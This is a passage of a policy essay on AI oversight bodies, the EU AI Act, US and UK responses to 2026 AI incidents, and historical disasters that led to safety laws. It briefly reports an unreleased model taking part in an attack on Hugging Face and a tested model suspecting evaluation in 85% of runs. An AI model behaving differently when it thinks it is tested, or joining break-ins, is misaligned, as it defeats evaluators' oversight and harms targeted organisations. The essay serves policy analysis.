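The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, and set August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement. The office can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model that may be dangerous. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

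| Body | Access to models | Can it restrict a model? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | No | What the institute chooses to publish |
| CAISSI (US) | Voluntary for unreleased models | No | Little research by November 2026 |
| Agencies under Order 14409 (US) | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | No | The assessments are secret |
| AI Office (EU) | Compulsory | Yes, in the EU | Limited, because the act protects trade secrets |

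The EU's powers apply most clearly to models that are on sale. It is less clear whether they would cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Office both tests and regulates, as NHTSA does for cars, so it can act on its own findings but may have to judge whether its own rules contributed to an accident.

### The letter of November 29

De Zoete and Burnikell's letter to Burnham drew heavily on the institute's own testing. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the figures on hacking. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February it was doubling in under five months, or more than fivefold a year, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still.

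*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes more of the letter. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. If it behaved well because of that suspicion, only the other 15% of runs are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

The institute relied on developers' figures for how much AI research had been automated. Anthropic reported that AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. The institute could measure a model's hacking ability, but it had no right to inspect a company's records to see how much research the models were doing. This lack of access mattered because the letter's main warning was about that research. De Zoete and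 Burnikell believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee it.

Burnham responded within a day. He called for international agreement on four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
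- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He hopes other governments will accept the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact", named after the city where he will host the G20 summit in November 2027. Until then, the government is asking companies to be transparent and offering to evaluate their models. The second and third guardrails describe powers that the British institute does not have at home, and his announcement did not include a bill to grant them.

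The announcement did include one bill, already before Parliament, which would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Its duties fall on the organizations that attackers target and their suppliers, not on AI developers. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which officials thought AI tools had made possible, then led ministers to promise an amendment requiring the government to review whether the bill should also cover public services.

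The attack led to a change in a bill, while the letter led to a proposal for international talks. This comparison is slightly unfair to the institute, because there was a suitable cyber bill to amend but no bill on frontier models. It's also hard to separate the letter's influence from the attack's, since Burnham cited both on the same day. Woollacott adds that organizations reported more AI-assisted attacks to Britain's cyber security center in November than in the previous six months combined. The public was also paying attention. According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), the AI minister advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks.

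### Test results or incidents

Executive Order 14409 preceded the Hugging Face attack, so that attack cannot have prompted it. The order concerns hacking, which testers can measure better than most other dangers, and it came soon after models had begun to complete simulated attacks from beginning to end. Evidence of what models could do therefore probably influenced the order more than any accident did. But that evidence may not have come from a public institute, since developers run similar tests.

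Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators probably settled the text before the summer's incidents, since their spring session usually ends in May. Auditors need a standard to check against, which the boiler inspectors of 1838 lacked. Illinois auditors will have a similar problem if they have only each company's own safety policy to go by. An institute's test methods could help fill that gap by 2028, when the audits start.

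The EU's act is older than either. Legislators wrote most of its rules for general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reached political agreement in December 2023. Britain had launched the first institute only a month earlier, so they could hardly have used institute findings. ChatGPT's popularity had drawn their attention to these models, and there had been no major accident.

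People who called for new laws in the autumn of 2026 mostly cited incidents. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen others sent a letter to Senate leaders on September 16. They based their case on "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and on whistleblowers, and did not mention any institute's test results. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a British committee chair asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack.

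### Focusing events

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed 247 people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to explain why governments take up some problems and ignore others. He concluded that three things happen fairly independently: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes. A new law becomes likely when the three coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster can open a window, but it usually closes soon, so the proposal adopted tends to be one somebody had already prepared.

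In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied disasters as focusing events, which he defined as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. He found that disasters differed in how much they changed the debate. A network of earthquake scientists and engineers came to Congress with proposals, while there was much less of a network for hurricanes.

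The historical cases fit this account fairly well:

| Event | What followed | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Moselle explosion, April 1838 | Steamboat act, July 1838 | Franklin Institute's experiments and draft law |
| Henry Clay fire, July 1852 | Stronger act, August 1852 | The same draft law, and 14 years' experience of a weak one |
| Rockne crash, March 1931 | Public findings on air accidents, 1934 | A similar arrangement for railroads |
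| Elixir deaths, 1937 | Drug safety law, 1938 | A bill that Congress had considered since 1933 |
| General Motors scandal, March 1966 | Car safety act, September 1966 | Cornell's injury records and federal purchasing tests |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Wider use of risk assessment | The Reactor Safety Study and its review |

Congress could act quickly after the *Henry Clay* disaster because the technical provisions had been available since 1836. The boat had been racing another on the Hudson River, with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, when it caught fire, and at least 70 people died. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 Washington University Law Review note, points out that Congress passed the 1852 act only 33 days later. The note mistakenly calls the fire an explosion. Congress could not have worked out rules for hydrostatic tests and boiler iron in 33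 days, and a fire would not have shown what those rules should be.

The size of a disaster does not determine how quickly a law follows. In April 1865 the steamboat Sultana, overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress took almost six years to put steamboat inspectors under national supervision. The explosion came less than two weeks after President Lincoln's death, when the public was preoccupied with other events.

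Governments have also acted without a disaster at home. France restricted boilers while it still had few of them. Congress limited nuclear liability because the industry wanted it to, and set safety requirements for cars the government bought before it set them for other cars. Each of these measures faced less resistance than a general rule for an established industry would have. An institute that wants early rules might therefore look first at AI the government buys, or at kinds of AI that few companies sell yet.

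All these cases ended in some kind of law, so they cannot show how often a disaster leads to no law. The AI incidents of 2026 also fit Birkland's definition only partly. They were sudden and suggested that worse could happen, but few people could see that they had been harmed, and not everyone learned of the incidents at the same time. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach at least six weeks before the Australian public did. A company that controls when news comes out can weaken an event's political effect, even unintentionally.

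### Building measures in advance

The British institute's view of its role resembles Kingdon's account of specialists who prepare proposals before a policy window opens. In its October 2026 paper on best practice, AISI says it wants to work out good technical practices with developers and is not seeking to mandate requirements for them. These practices "could later inform formal technical standards". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes this as a delicate path, because calls for regulation are growing while the institute still needs companies to cooperate.

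California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is good evidence that laws need such work. The bill covered models that had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and had also cost more than $100 million. Legislators were using computing and money as stand-ins for danger, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains how quickly they would have gone out of date. One projection had the cost of 10²⁶ operations falling from $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If the decline is steady, the cost in millions of dollars after $t$ years is

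$$C(t) = 155 \times \left(\frac{31}{155}\right)^{t/5}$$

which falls below 100 after about 1.4 years. From 2025 on, a developer could have exceeded the computing limit and still escaped the law. By 2029 a model would have needed more than three times as much computing to be covered. The bill let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but not the one for cost.

An early draft had also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as those above the computing threshold. That clause would have dealt with the problem, but legislators removed it after companies objected. If there had been an accepted public test of dangerous abilities, legislators could have defined "perform as well" precisely, and the clause would have been harder to attack as vague. Federal purchasing standards gave car regulators a similar starting point in 1966.

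The law review note concludes from the history of steamboats and food that regulation succeeds only with technical expertise, central oversight and ways of adapting to new technology. This overstates the need for central oversight, since explosions fell sharply after 1852 under largely local inspectors. The note also criticizes both the 1838 act and SB 1047 for leaving details to be settled later, but a law has to leave some details open if it is to adapt. The problem with the 1838 act was that it left them to individual inspectors who often knew little about boilers, whereas the 1852 act let experienced inspectors meet and make rules together.

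One objection is that good measures can go unused for a long time while people keep dying, as happened with most of the Franklin Institute's draft law. Developers who help write the practices may also steer them toward what they already do. This risk is hard to avoid while developers have most of the relevant knowledge, but an institute can reduce it by publishing its reasons and inviting critics to respond.

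### Compulsory access and publication

ARI and its allies think voluntary arrangements will keep falling short. They want the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, and they want states to stay free to pass stricter rules than Congress. ControlAI goes further and wants the government to license frontier developers.

The events of 2026 give them a strong argument. A request from the White House was enough to cut off the British institute's access, and the institute had to rely on companies' own figures when it warned the prime minister about AI that builds AI. Companies can also decline outside scrutiny, and the careless ones, which need it most, have good reason to do so.

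The Federation of American Scientists makes a narrower criticism of Order 14409, arguing that no outsider can catch a mistake because the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to assess the evaluation standards. The government funds these centers under agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

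This would probably improve the tests, but it would not make the assessors fully independent. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the centers would be checking an agency of the department that appoints them. They would also work in secret. The federation's second proposal, that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, would do more for outsiders. The order gives no criteria, so a company that the government turns down cannot tell whether the decision was fair.

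Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that it has already let the British institute test dozens of models. Developers may tell more to a body that cannot punish them, just as air crash witnesses told the Commerce Department more when it questioned them in private. Publishing every result could also help attackers.

These are reasons to protect what people tell testers and to redact dangerous details, but much weaker reasons to let a company decide whether anyone tests its model at all. An AI law could borrow from the aviation law of 1934 and require access while limiting how regulators and courts may use what engineers disclose. However, a legal power of access would achieve little without an institute skilled enough to use it.

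### Rules for the wrong hazards

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded several AI companies, argued in 2024 that SB 1047 regulated how companies develop AI, when the danger came from people who misuse it. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered. Both men were saying that legislators, without experience of real failures, had probably guessed wrong about the source of the danger.

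Two years later, British politicians still disagreed about what the rules should target. In September 2026 more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A month later Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on which risks the rules should address.

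The summer's incidents partly support this objection. In 2023 the British institute listed both cyberattacks and loss of control among its priorities, so it had identified the right kinds of danger. But people mostly expected the danger to begin when a developer released a model. The summer's break-ins happened during developers' own tests, which a law requiring evaluation only before release would not have covered.

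In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a way to act without knowing which failure will come first. They call AI transformative but expect that how fast people and organizations change will determine how fast its effects arrive. They describe societal resilience as the most neglected defense and want institutions reformed. Better protected computers, for example, would help against a criminal with an AI model, a runaway agent, or a hacker with no AI. The British cyber bill is partly a resilience measure.

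Resilience is a good choice when a society can absorb the first few failures and learn from them, but a worse one if the first serious failure is very large or AI advances faster than institutions can adapt. Kapoor and his colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. De Zoete and Burnikell are more worried that oversight will fall behind. The two groups disagree largely about speed. The institutes' repeated measurements of what models can do are some of the best evidence on that question, though they don't show how fast organizations will use those abilities.

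Waiting for accidents is not a reliable way to find the right hazard, as the British army's ban on monoplanes showed. The Reactor Safety Study did better by drawing attention to small leaks and human error before the Three Mile Island accident. An AI safety institute could do similar work by studying how separate failures combine, as well as testing whether a model can complete a dangerous task.

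### Incumbents and delay

In 2024 the startup investor Y Combinator and more than 140 young AI companies signed a letter against SB 1047. They argued that the technology was still changing and that a fixed computing threshold might not capture the risks of future models. Other critics expected the bill to favor the largest developers, because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million audit, for example, would be 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Investors also feared that developers would stop sharing open models if they could be liable for what others did with them.

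History gives them some support. The fusible alloy requirement of 1852 nearly gave Cadwallader Evans a monopoly, and the largest meatpackers came to support federal inspection when it suited them. The law review note adds Britain's Red Flag Acts. From 1865 a person had to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and the speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament had in mind heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads, but a version of the law was still in force when light gasoline cars arrived 30 years later, and Parliament didn't exempt them until 1896. The law can't have helped British carmakers, but it's hard to know how much it held them back, since French and German engineers were ahead for other reasons too.

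To protect against this, a rule can exempt small companies, state the result that a developer must achieve without prescribing the method, and expire unless legislators renew it. But a small company exempt from the rule may build a dangerous model, and falling training costs make that more likely each year.

Testing also need not cause a long delay. Order 14409 asks for up to 30 days. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every five months, it grows by about 15% in 30 days, which is roughly the improvement a developer's customers would miss if testing added the full period to the schedule. But AISI estimated that closed models lead open ones in hacking by four to seven months, and 30 days is between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. If defenders have to wait while an open model catches up, they lose some of the time the lead was supposed to give them. Letting trusted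 partners start sooner would help them but increase their advantage over everyone else.

Voluntary schemes can entrench large companies too. A developer with staff in Washington and London can help write best practices and arrange early testing more easily than a startup. The government also chooses its trusted partners without published criteria. With a binding rule, a startup can at least read it and challenge it in court if it thinks the rule is unfair.
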